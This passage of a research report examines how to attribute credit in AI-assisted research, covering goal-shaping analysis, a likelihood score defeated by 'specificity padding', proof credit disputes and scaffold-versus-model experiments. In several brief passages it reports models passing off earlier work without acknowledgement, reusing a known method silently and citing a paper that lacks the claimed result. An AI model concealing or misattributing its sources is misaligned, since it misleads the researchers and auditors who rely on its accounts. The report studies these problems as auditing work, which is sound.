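3. Judge whether each action led to a requirement directly, indirectly or not at all.
4. Add up the scores for each participant.

Participant p's contribution to requirement r is the sum of the influence scores I(a → r) over all of p's actions a, with separate sums for shaping goals and for carrying them out. Suppose a direct influence scores 1 and an indirect one 0.5. In the invented project, the agent's proposal of the new measure of difficulty scores 1, and the researcher's message that prompted it scores 0.5. She would get a third of the credit for that requirement, even though she never mentioned the measure.

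Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. People did 75 to 89 per cent of the goal-shaping, depending on the kind of task, while models did 96 to 99 per cent of the execution. The models had more influence on specific requirements than on overall aims. In manual checks, each step of the analysis was over 90 per cent accurate.

They also compared ordinary chats with logs of more autonomous agents. In data analysis, the models created 47 per cent of the requirements in chats, while the agents created 6 per cent. An agent that does more of the work therefore doesn't necessarily set more of the goals. The cause of the difference is uncertain because the two sets of logs also differ in other ways, including the models used.

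None of these conversations was a full research project, so it is unclear how well CoTrace would work on one. Its formula also doesn't weight requirements by importance, so an agent that made fifty small decisions about file names and chart colours could get more credit than a person who corrected the central idea.

A simpler approach is to measure how much the human's prompt helps a language model predict the final text. The model gives each successive word, or part of a word, a probability. The *surprisal* of a word is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats. A word with a probability of 10 per cent has a surprisal of 2.3 nats, and one with a probability of 90 per cent has 0.1. If x is the prompt and y is the text, the score is

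φ = 1 − I(y | x) / I(y)

where I(y) is the total surprisal of the text without the prompt, and I(y | x) is the total with it. If the prompt reduces the surprisal from 100 nats to 40, the score is 1 − 40/100, or 0.6. A user of the score would conclude that the human contributed 60 per cent of the text.

Xie and colleagues proposed this score in 2026. It falls, as it should, when the human supplies a summary instead of a full draft, or a title instead of a summary. It matches 96 per cent of people's judgements about which of two texts had more human input.

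However, Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, found an easy way to defeat it. They added eight random identifiers, such as "PX-7A9-A11", to a prompt and asked the model to include them in its article, a technique they call *specificity padding*. A model can predict a random string almost perfectly with the prompt but hardly at all without it, so the string gets nearly full credit as a human contribution.

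The effect on the total follows from how the score weights each part of a text. Suppose an article has 400 nats of surprisal and a score of 0.40, and the identifiers add 100 nats with a score of 0.95. The article now has four-fifths of the surprisal and the identifiers one-fifth, so the combined score is

0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51

The human's apparent share rises by 11 percentage points even though no new idea has been added. In the experiments, padding raised the scores of news articles by 13 to 27 points on average, depending on the model. With one model, articles written from a title and eight identifiers scored higher than articles written from the key ideas.

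The score also depends on which prompt the evaluator sees. For one model, the same padded articles averaged 0.85 when the evaluator had the full prompt and 0.15 when the prompt lacked the identifiers. An AI company with complete logs and a journal with only the visible request could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

A better formula would solve only part of the problem, because a person may have pasted in a prompt that another model wrote. If the prompt accounts for 60 per cent of the text, the human contribution could be 60 per cent or zero. An evaluator who cannot tell which can do no better than guess 30 per cent, which is off by 30 points either way. Amin and colleagues conclude that measuring human contribution requires evidence of how people produced the text, such as a record of who wrote each prompt.

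Even if nobody cheated, the score would work poorly for research. The researcher's six words on Saturday would barely help a model predict a 6,000-word paper, while a long list of formatting rules might help a lot.

### Disclosure in FirstProof

Several teams received the same FirstProof research problems at the same time, so differences in their disclosure are easy to see. The organisers released the ten problems on 5 February 2026 and published their own solutions after a deadline on 13 February.

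DeepMind's team pasted the problem statements into Aletheia without changing them. They used a prompt written in advance to have the model check each answer and format it for typesetting, so nobody had to edit it, even for layout. The team published its prompts and outputs, so readers can see that people chose between the two runs but gave no mathematical hints.

OpenAI put forward six solutions as "highly likely" to be correct. Feng and colleagues report that OpenAI acknowledged human guidance but did not disclose what it was. This is a competitor's account, though it cites a public post. "Guidance" could range from asking the model to continue to suggesting the key step of a proof.

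Feng and colleagues give these results for the problems that at least one of the two teams claimed to have solved.

| Problem | DeepMind's Aletheia | OpenAI's internal model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Flawed |
| 4 | No solution | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Correct |
| 6 | No solution | Correct |
| 7 | Correct | Not claimed |
| 8 | Correct according to 5 of 7 experts | Not claimed |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
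| 10 | Correct | Correct |

The totals are six for DeepMind and five for OpenAI, but they aren't comparable if people helped with one set and not the other. The individual problems are more informative. The organisers found that a public model, GPT-5.2 Pro, could already solve problems 9 and 10 without help, so OpenAI's guidance was probably unnecessary there. Aletheia solved problem 5 without hints, and researchers at the software company Cursor produced an autonomous solution to problem 6.

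That leaves problem 4, for which Feng and colleagues knew of no credible autonomous solution. If OpenAI's staff only asked the model to continue or to write its proof more clearly, the solution is strong evidence of what the model could do on its own, but if they suggested the approach, it is evidence of what the model could do with a mathematician's help. An auditor would need the prompts for problem 4 to find out what the staff contributed.

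## Ideas taken from earlier human work

Even when nobody steers a run, a key idea can come from someone who had no part in the project. Models learn from text that includes research papers and can reproduce an idea from it without looking anything up. Ideas can also come from a paper that a person attaches to the prompt or that the system finds during the run. Finally, a researcher may describe an unpublished idea to a chatbot or coding agent, and if the company trains on its users' data, the idea can influence a later model.

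All researchers build on other people's work, so a borrowed idea doesn't discredit a result. An auditor asks only whether the decisive step was already available to the system and whether the write-up acknowledged its source. The decisive step is the part that a competent researcher in the field could not have filled in routinely.

In the hypothetical image classifier project, the decisive step was to judge a picture's difficulty by how often a small network gets it wrong. Suppose someone had proposed this measure in a workshop paper years earlier. If the agent cites the paper, readers know that it applied a known method to a new problem; otherwise, they will probably credit the model with inventing the method.

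### Plagiarism in research proposals

Reviewers usually judge whether a proposal seems new, which depends on what they happen to have read. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead asked 13 experts to search for existing work that resembled 50 research documents written by language models. The experts judged that 24 per cent of the documents either paraphrased earlier work, with methods that matched one to one, or borrowed significantly from it. These documents did not acknowledge the earlier work.

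That is 12 documents, so the true share for such systems could be from about 14 to 37 per cent. It could be higher, because an expert who finds no match may have missed one. But experts who have been told to look for similarities may be quick to see them. To show that models borrow more than people do, the same experts would also have to judge human proposals. The documents came from models of early 2025 or before, so the figure is a poor guide to current models.

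The documents got past the automatic plagiarism detectors built into the systems. In controlled experiments, Gupta and Pruthi found that detectors were also inadequate at catching ideas that a model had plagiarised deliberately, probably because many such tools compare wording, and a model can describe an old method in entirely new words. The novelty check in The AI Scientist, which passed micro-batching as a new idea, had a similar weakness.

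### Google's AI co-scientist

In February 2025, Google announced the AI co-scientist, a group of agents that use its Gemini models to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Its best-known result concerns cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria by exploiting viruses. These viruses have a head that holds DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium. Cf-PICIs make their own heads but have to take tails from viruses.

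José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know why the same cf-PICIs turn up in many species of bacteria. They had found, but not yet published, that the heads can join with tails from many different viruses, which lets the cf-PICIs enter new species. They put the question to the co-scientist, and two days later its top-ranked hypothesis was the same explanation.

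Part of the answer was already in a paper the group published in 2023, whose title stated that these elements steal virus tails to spread in nature. New Scientist reported in March 2025 that the co-scientist had received this paper along with the question. The remaining step was to recognize that the tails could also come from viruses outside the cell. According to New Scientist, the researchers had at first assumed that the elements could only use tails from viruses infecting the same cell. The system may have succeeded partly because it did not make that assumption.

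Google presented the case as an independent discovery that matched unpublished experiments. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not. He later told New Scientist that everything had already been published, but in separate pieces, which the system had put together.

These descriptions are compatible, because the complete hypothesis was new to the public but the idea of stolen tails was two years old. Combining the pieces was still useful, since specialists had taken years to do it. But the people who wrote the prompt knew the answer, and they asked why an element that steals tails appears in so many species, which is a fairly strong hint that the tails are the explanation. People also did the laboratory work that confirmed the hypothesis.

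Rerunning the co-scientist without the 2023 paper would help show how much the paper mattered. It wouldn't settle the question, because the paper had been public for well over a year and Gemini may have learned its contents in training.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Two credit disputes from 2026 concern proofs by OpenAI's systems. Both proofs are correct, and only the origin of the ideas is at issue.

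The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that a smooth outside force can push a fluid from rest to unlimited speeds in a finite time. As Scientific American notes, this solves the Millennium Prize problem as written. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic researcher, had announced a related result 12 hours earlier, according to Quanta Magazine. Working in a private capacity, they had proved a similar breakdown for the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction. They had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

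Buckmaster asked OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck whether the company's model had been able to see his Codex prompts, which he and Alpöge had believed were private. By Buckmaster's account in Scientific American, Bubeck said no but would not say whether training had involved user data. Buckmaster also found OpenAI's approach suspicious. Very few people were trying to break the equations with a smooth force, and he doubted a model would choose that approach within days from the problem statement alone. He has said he does not know whether OpenAI used his data and is not accusing anyone.

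OpenAI denies having used the pair's work. Its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) states that neither the company's researchers nor its agents saw any of that work before its release. OpenAI also says it gave all four versions of the official problem to separate groups of agents. Two versions would prove that the equations are always well behaved, and two would disprove it. Both disproof versions include a smooth force, so the agents needed no tip to consider that route. The company adds that the proofs differ significantly. For the Euler equations, even the results differ, because OpenAI's agents proved a breakdown without any outside force.

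OpenAI's statements on training are harder to reconcile. The company writes that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. But according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, it also said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training. Both statements can be true if the first refers to older prompts. The pair obtained their Euler result on 15 August, so the two months include their main breakthrough but not the earlier part of the project, which had lasted most of a year. Outsiders would need OpenAI's training records to check either statement.

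Information can also pass between people. OpenAI acknowledges that it began its effort on 1 September after hearing a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and later realised the rumour was related to Buckmaster and Alpöge. Such a rumour suggests that a large investment could pay off, even though it contains no mathematics. OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

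Buckmaster's allegation goes further: according to Scientific American, he claims that OpenAI took up the proof after learning that the pair were using a specific method on a related problem. Knowing the method would have given OpenAI's staff a mathematical hint as well as a reason to start. OpenAI denies this allegation too.

The company's own account describes substantial human steering. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours, and staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the Euler proof. They encouraged groups of agents to try different approaches, then used Codex to collect the most useful insights and pass them between groups. One group of roughly 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. An accurate record of the project would have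 to list these staff decisions even if no outside idea had reached the agents.

Both teams may have relied heavily on the same earlier work. Buckmaster attributes much of his success to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had produced breakdowns in fluid equations using rougher forces. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they may have found this strategy in published papers without any leak. An auditor could search the agents' logs for the two mathematicians' names and papers. A match would offer an innocent explanation for the similarity between the teams' approaches, and the auditor could then check whether OpenAI's write-up gives the two mathematicians enough credit.

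The two sides also disagree about private talks on how to announce the results. The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck denies trying to strip Alpöge of credit and has apologised for one remark. OpenAI had finished its proof before the talks began, so the talks have no bearing on where its ideas came from.

### The Yang–Mills proof

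OpenAI's system proved that a quantum version of Yang–Mills theory, the kind of theory physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, exists mathematically in four dimensions. The system wrote the proof in Lean. A committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed the proof and made a finding about credit.

*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports the committee's finding that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited". The committee also had to check that OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. The formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills, but the submission passed the stronger tests that the committee then wrote.

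This finding resolves the question about acknowledgement but reveals little about the decisive step. A proof can rely heavily on older constructions and still add something that experts had failed to find. In its statement of 25 November, the committee does not name the earlier work or explain how the system came to use it, so readers cannot tell from the statement how much was new.

Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show who thought of its steps. Feng and colleagues write that accurate attribution "cannot be guaranteed by formal verification". This is one reason they think people should write mathematics papers and take responsibility for everything in them, even when the AI's contribution would normally earn it co-authorship.

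In *Rethinking Publication*, Lu, Karanjai and colleagues (2026) propose that reviewers first judge whether a result holds, and then grade the human contribution by whether the best AI system of the time could have produced the work. The second judgement doesn't depend on authors being honest about their use of AI. They cite an analysis of more than 75,000 papers in which about 0.1 per cent disclosed any use of AI, although 70 per cent of journals required disclosure.

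They accept that some uncertainty about attribution will always remain. This seems reasonable for a journal, since engineers and mathematicians can rely on a correct theorem regardless of who thought of it. Their proposal is less useful to an auditor, because a claim that an AI made a discovery on its own is a claim about where the ideas came from.

Experts can sometimes trace the ideas in an AI proof to earlier human work quite easily, as with an OpenAI proof in quantum computing theory. The proof concerns games whose players share entangled particles, and how fast their chance of winning every round falls as they play more rounds at once. Henry Yuen explains in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he proved a slow, polynomial rate of decline in 2016 but could not prove an exponential one. OpenAI's proof starts where his 2016 paper stopped. Yuen thinks it gets further by using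 tricks that specialists in two other areas of mathematics probably already knew between them.

The necessary ideas were therefore available, but nobody had combined them to solve this problem. A month earlier, Yuen had tried GPT-5.5 on it, and the model had made little progress. That model presumably had access to most of the relevant literature too, so access alone was not enough. This is some evidence that the newer system combined the ideas itself, although OpenAI probably also used far more computing power than Yuen did.

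### Searching for the source

An auditor should begin by describing the decisive step in a sentence or two, without the paper's terminology, because another field may have a different name for the same idea. The auditor should then search the literature from before the model's *training cutoff*, the date after which its training data contains no new text. If the system could search the web, the auditor's search has to extend to the date of the run. Specialists in neighbouring fields should help, since keyword searches miss a lot.

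The source of an idea may be in an unlikely place. Feng and colleagues found that Erdős problem 397, which dates from 1980 and was still listed as open, was nearly identical to a question in a 2012 exam used to choose China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The solutions to several other Erdős problems were also rediscoveries.

Auditors should also check the citations the system supplies. One of Google DeepMind's models credited a "classical result" to a real 1976 paper that does not contain it. A mistake like this can give credit to the wrong person while making the work look carefully sourced.

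A model may arrive at an idea independently, as people often do, so finding an earlier source proves that the idea was available but not that the system used it.

### Reading the logs

To see whether the system used the source, the auditor can find where the decisive step first appears in the logs and check what the model had received just before. If the step appears right after an agent opened a paper that contains it, it fairly clearly came from that paper. The logs need to include search results, attached files, saved memories and messages from other agents.

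The agents' logs can be far too long to read. In solving the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 3,000 years of full-time work to read them all. An auditor would have to search for names, formulas and key phrases, or have another model do it. A summary is a poor substitute for the full logs. Yuen calls the reasoning document that OpenAI released with its quantum proof "interesting but opaque".

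A model may have memorised an idea even if a complete log shows no trace of the source. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. The model can then reproduce an idea without opening a stored copy of the paper, so the scaffold has no event to record. The model may not mention where the idea came from, or it may write out a derivation that makes a remembered step look new. In one test of AI research ability, for example, models reused a known training method without saying so.

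A calculation shows how little a clean log may prove. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the model remembered the decisive step from a certain paper. Suppose also that a model mentions its source in 30 per cent of such cases, and that it would never mention the paper if it had found the step independently. If the log contains no mention, the chance that the model remembered the step is

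(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.41

Logs are good evidence about which documents an agent opened during a run, but weak evidence about whether an idea came from its training data. An auditor might think there is a 50 per cent chance that the agent took an idea from an earlier paper, and then find no trace of the paper in the log. If the auditor suspects that the agent learned the idea in training, the estimate falls only to 41 per cent. If the auditor instead suspects that the agent opened the paper during the run, and the log records 99 per cent of such events, the estimate falls to about 1 per cent.

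### Withholding the source

A more direct test is to run the system again without the suspected source. This is easy if the source was an attached file or a web page that the tester can block. Suppose the source is a paper, and the system finds the decisive step in 14 of 20 runs with it and 3 of 20 without it. The difference is 55 percentage points, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 25 points, so the paper almost certainly helped. The three successes without it are harder to interpret, because the model may have found the step independently or remembered it from training.

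Removing a paper from the training data would mean training the model again, which is too expensive for most large models. The tester could instead use an older model whose training cutoff came before the paper. If the older model finds the step, it didn't need the paper. If it fails, the reason is unclear, because older models are usually weaker in other ways too.

Another option is to test the model on similar problems whose answers nobody has published. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes how the physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague collected 50 such problems from researchers, each of which would take a leading physicist about a day. GPT-6 Astra seemed to solve nearly 90 per cent of them, with a single human prompt for each. When the team showed it the human solutions to the problems it had apparently missed, it pointed out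 subtle errors in those solutions, and its true score turned out to be 49 out of 50.

The corrected answers are especially good evidence against copying, because the people who set those problems had got them wrong. The methods may still have come from published work, and people chose problems with definite answers. The test shows that a current model can do difficult research calculations without having seen the answer, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a good result must have been memorized. But it doesn't show where the decisive step in other work came from.

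Ideas from users' conversations are the hardest for outsiders to trace, because there may be no public document to find. The company would have to disclose which user data went into training, from what dates, and which employees had access to the conversations. Researchers who use AI companies' tools for unpublished work can reduce the risk of a leak by opting out of training where the service allows it, or by running an open model on their own computers. If they also keep dated drafts and copies of their prompts, an auditor can compare any similar result that appears later with what they typed and when.

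## Separating the software scaffold from the model

Even a run with no human steering and no borrowed ideas depends on both the model and the scaffold that engineers wrote around it. Logs can't show how much each contributed, because everything the model wrote was a response to what the scaffold sent it. To measure that, a tester has to change one and keep the other the same.

### Crossing models with scaffolds

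A *crossed experiment* runs every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. For example, a tester could run a weaker and a stronger model, first alone (in a minimal loop that runs the model's code and returns the output) and then in a carefully engineered research scaffold.

| | Alone | With the scaffold | Gain from the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Stronger model | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
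| Gain from the stronger model | 30 points | 50 points | |

The scaffold adds 20 points to the weaker model's success rate and 40 to the stronger one's. The difference between those gains, 20 points, is the *interaction*. If it were zero, the stronger model would have scored 60 per cent with the scaffold. A negative interaction would suggest that the scaffold mostly makes up for weaknesses that the stronger model doesn't have.

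Interactions are hard to measure precisely. With 100 tasks per combination, the scaffold's average gain of 30 points has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 8 points, and the interaction has a margin of about 16 points. A tester would need four times as many tasks to measure the interaction as precisely as the average gain.

Every combination should also get the same amount of computing. A scaffold that tries ten programs and keeps the best may beat a single attempt only because it had more tries. Yamada and colleagues found that The AI Scientist's papers scored higher when its tree search could try more programs, with the rest of the scaffold unchanged. The tester has to decide whether "the same amount" means the same number of tokens or the same cost, since a stronger model usually costs more per token.

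### Dividing the credit

The stronger model with the scaffold scores 70 points more than the weaker model alone. A team that built the scaffold first would see its score rise from 10 to 30 to 80, and credit the scaffold with 20 points and the model with 50. A team that got the stronger model first would see its score rise from 10 to 40 to 80, and credit the scaffold with 40 points and the model with 30. Both teams end up with the same system, so the order of the upgrades is a poor basis for dividing the credit.

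The *Shapley value* avoids this problem by averaging over every possible order. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of players who cooperate. If v(S) is the score with a set of parts S in place, and there are n parts in total, the value of part i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out part i. The second bracket is the gain from adding part i to that set. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. With two parts there are only two orders, so each counts for half:

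scaffold = ½ × 20 + ½ × 40 = 30 points

model = ½ × 50 + ½ × 30 = 40 points

The two values add up to the full gain of 70 points. Each value is what that part adds by itself, 20 points for the scaffold and 30 for the model, plus half of the 20-point interaction.

The method works for any number of parts, so an auditor could add a template as a third part. However, it requires a score for every combination. Three parts have 8 combinations and ten have 1,024, which would take far too long to test on a system that takes days to write a paper.

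### Problems the Shapley value leaves open

The result depends on the baseline. Suppose the tester replaces the minimal loop with a good general-purpose coding agent, with which the weaker model scores 25 per cent and the stronger one 65. The research scaffold now adds only 5 points to the weaker model's score and 15 to the stronger one's, so its Shapley value falls from 30 to 10. The model's value rises from 40 to 45, even though the research scaffold and the final score of 80 haven't changed.

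The coding agent is a good baseline for measuring what a research team's engineering adds to software that anyone can download. The minimal loop is better for measuring how much human-written software contributes altogether, because many engineers worked on the coding agent too.

The Shapley value is also uninformative when neither improvement works without the other. If the system scores 80 per cent with both improvements and zero with only one or neither, the formula gives each 40 points. The split is even because the formula treats the improvements equally, and further tests of the same combinations couldn't support a different one. It would be clearer to report that the system needed both.

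Finally, the points a scaffold adds to the score may have little to do with how much work people put into it. A scaffold that adds 30 points could have taken its engineers an afternoon or three years to build.

### Changing only the model

Sakana ran the template-based version of The AI Scientist on the diffusion template with four models, and mean paper scores ranged from 1.3 to 2.97 across the models on a ten-point scale. All four had the same starting code and fixed workflow, so the gap comes from the models themselves or from how well each one suited the scaffold.

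The template-free version shows a similar pattern over time. Yamada and colleagues tried many models in it and found that paper scores rose with the model's release date, a correlation very unlikely to be due to chance. Papers from the more recent models came close to workshop standard. This version normally uses several models, including o3 for ideas and Claude Sonnet 4 for code, so anyone repeating the comparison should state which of them changed.

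An automated reviewer gave all these scores without seeing the code, so a newer model could earn a higher score by describing the same experiment more convincingly. Researchers could check for this by reading the code behind a random sample of papers from each model. They also can't use the scores to estimate how much the scaffold contributed, since every paper came from a system with a scaffold.

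### Changing only the scaffold

Google DeepMind made the opposite comparison, between two agents that used the same underlying model. Aletheia's scaffold has the model check and revise its own solutions, while Gemini Deep Think explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Feng and colleagues gave Deep Think the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered correctly. Deep Think solved 8 of them, using about twice as much computing per problem as Aletheia.

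This comparison is biased towards Aletheia because the team chose the problems from Aletheia's successes, so Deep Think could at best have tied. To see how large the bias can be, suppose two equally good agents each have a 62 per cent chance of solving any one of 21 problems. On average, the results would look like this.

| | Second agent succeeds | Second agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| First agent succeeds | 8 | 5 |
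| First agent fails | 5 | 3 |

Suppose two agents each solve 13 problems, eight of them the same. A tester who gives the second agent only the problems the first one solved will see a score of 13 to 8. DeepMind compared Aletheia with Deep Think this way, leaving out the other 687 Erdős problems, so Deep Think may have been able to solve some that Aletheia could not. But Deep Think also used more computing than Aletheia, and with an equal budget it might have solved fewer than eight.

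In five of the 13 cases, Aletheia answered by pointing to a published solution. Deep Think got one of those five right and seven of the other eight. If the type of problem made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about 3 per cent of the time. Aletheia's main advantage on these problems may have been that it was better at finding papers, but this is only a suggestion, because I noticed the pattern after seeing the results.

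Feng and colleagues also gave Deep Think the prompts behind five research papers that Aletheia had contributed to, this time with a similar amount of computing power. Deep Think essentially succeeded on three, although one of its bounds was weaker than Aletheia's. It failed all three prompts for the paper whose mathematics came entirely from Aletheia. The same bias applies, since these were again prompts that had worked well for Aletheia.

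Better evidence comes from problems the team didn't select in this way. On 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, Aletheia scored 93 per cent without tools, and beat Deep Think at every level of computing power the team tried. It also beat Deep Think on a set of PhD-level exercises. The scaffold therefore probably improves the model's mathematics. According to Feng and colleagues, a separate checking step helps the model find flaws it missed while writing.

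### METR's comparison with commercial coding agents

METR, which measures the time horizons of AI models, usually runs them in one of two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct or Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. Some readers suspected that commercial coding agents would do much better because companies have put so much work into them.

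METR (2026) tested this by comparing the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, and of GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe. It used *bootstrapping*, which means redrawing the results at random many times to see how often the order changes. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the redraws, which is almost even. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 per cent, which favours Triframe but is not statistically significant. METR had also found no major improvement in earlier, less thorough tests with other models.

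Raising the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result. METR acknowledges that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might do better in that scaffold, but doubts that it would more than double the time horizon, which still leaves room for a large effect. Both commercial agents are also designed for a person to check in on them. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering more help, although there was no user.

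METR's results are evidence that companies' extra engineering adds little on these tasks. But METR compared only good scaffolds, so a model in a poor one could still do much worse. The better scaffold may also depend on the model. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe.

### Changing both

Larger interactions appear on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can rerun a published paper's code and answer questions about the results. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran three models on 39 of these tasks. CORE-Agent is a scaffold made for this benchmark, and OpenCode is a general one.

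| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82% | 82% | 90% (Claude Code) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% | 92% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 85% | 95% (Codex) |

CORE-Agent was the best of the three scaffolds for Opus 4.6 and by far the worst for GPT-5.4. A tester who used only CORE-Agent would conclude that Opus 4.6 was 49 points better, while one who used only OpenCode would put GPT-5.4 slightly ahead. Some combinations of model and scaffold allowed more reasoning than others, but GPT-5.4 had the same reasoning setting in CORE-Agent and Codex.

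The logs show that the scaffold changed how the model tried to solve the problem, which helps to explain the gap. GPT-5.4 read its answer from a picture of a chart in 56 per cent of its CORE-Agent runs, compared with 1 per cent in Codex. Agents that did this after giving up on the original code were right only about half the time. Scaffolds can also make a difference when the overall scores are equal. Opus 4.5 scored the same in CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.

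In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a fuller crossed experiment, testing five models in each of three scaffolds on questions that involve web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56 per cent in ReAct and 84 per cent in a scaffold with separate planning, acting and rating roles. Both figures exclude runs affected by a software fault. Different tools may explain some of the 28-point gap, because ReAct had a different web browser and no text editor.

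In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) report how much of the variance, or spread, in results comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. They ran three models in two scaffolds on tasks from eight scientific domains, with more than 25,000 runs in all. The models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the variance that the analysis could explain, and the scaffold accounted for 1.5 per cent.

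These percentages depend heavily on which models and scaffolds the researchers compared. The three models ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, while both scaffolds were simple and let the model call tools. With three similar models and a wider range of scaffolds, the scaffold's share would probably have been much higher.

Public leaderboards cover many more combinations, but developers rarely test the same model in several scaffolds. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. Of the 111 models, 93 appeared in only one scaffold, so their results could not separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on 35 runs in which models and scaffolds overlapped, and did the same for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

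| Source of variation in ability | SWE-bench, all runs | SWE-bench, overlapping runs | Terminal-Bench, overlapping runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 53% | 81% | 91% |
| Scaffold | 38% | 14% | 5% |
| Particular pairing | 9% | 5% | 4% |

The scaffold's share on SWE-bench falls from 38 to 14 per cent when the analysis excludes runs where the scaffold's effect can't be separated from the model's. The plausible range for the 14 per cent figure is 2 to 39 per cent. The developers chose which models and scaffolds to combine, so the shares describe the leaderboard and don't establish cause and effect.

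A scaffold can help one model more than another even when the interaction between scaffold and model accounts for little of the variance in scores. In the worked example, the scaffold helps the stronger model twice as much as the weaker one, but the interaction accounts for only 4 per cent of the variance in the four scores. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, looked for interactions directly in the SWE-bench results and found that six of the nine they could test were statistically significant. The company EPAM's agent did better than another scaffold, Agentless, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but worse with GPT-4o.

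Liu and colleagues also found that one model's score could vary by up to 29.8 points between scaffolds. Scores also differed among three submissions that used the same model and the same EPAM agent, which solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 problems, presumably because the company kept changing the agent. An auditor should therefore record the scaffold's exact version as well as its name.

### Do scaffold effects shrink as models improve?

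On some benchmarks the gap between scaffolds has become much smaller. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6 and 53.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, depending on the scaffold. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2 to 77.6 per cent. Part of this smaller gap may be due to the model, because the lowest score came from the older Opus 4.

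*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. The gap in score between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three models. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

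However, scores near 100 per cent leave little room for a scaffold to help. Comparing *odds*, the number of successes per failure, partly corrects for this. A scaffold that doubles the odds raises a success rate of 50 per cent to 67, but raises a rate of 97 per cent only to 98.5. The table below compares the odds for the worst and best scaffolds. It includes a result from *SWE-Test* (2026), a hard test of finding software vulnerabilities.

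| Model and test | Worst scaffold | Best scaffold | Gap in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 or 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 73.2% | 77.6% | 4 | 1.3 |
| Inkling, SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 84.1% | 91.6% | 8 | 2.1 |
| Kimi K3, SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 96.0% | 97.7% | 2 | 1.8 |
| GLM-5.3, SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 1 | 1.3 |
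| Claude Opus 4.7, harder GAIA questions | 56% | 84% | 28 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6, SWE-Test | 3.7% | 16.7% | 13 | 5.2 |

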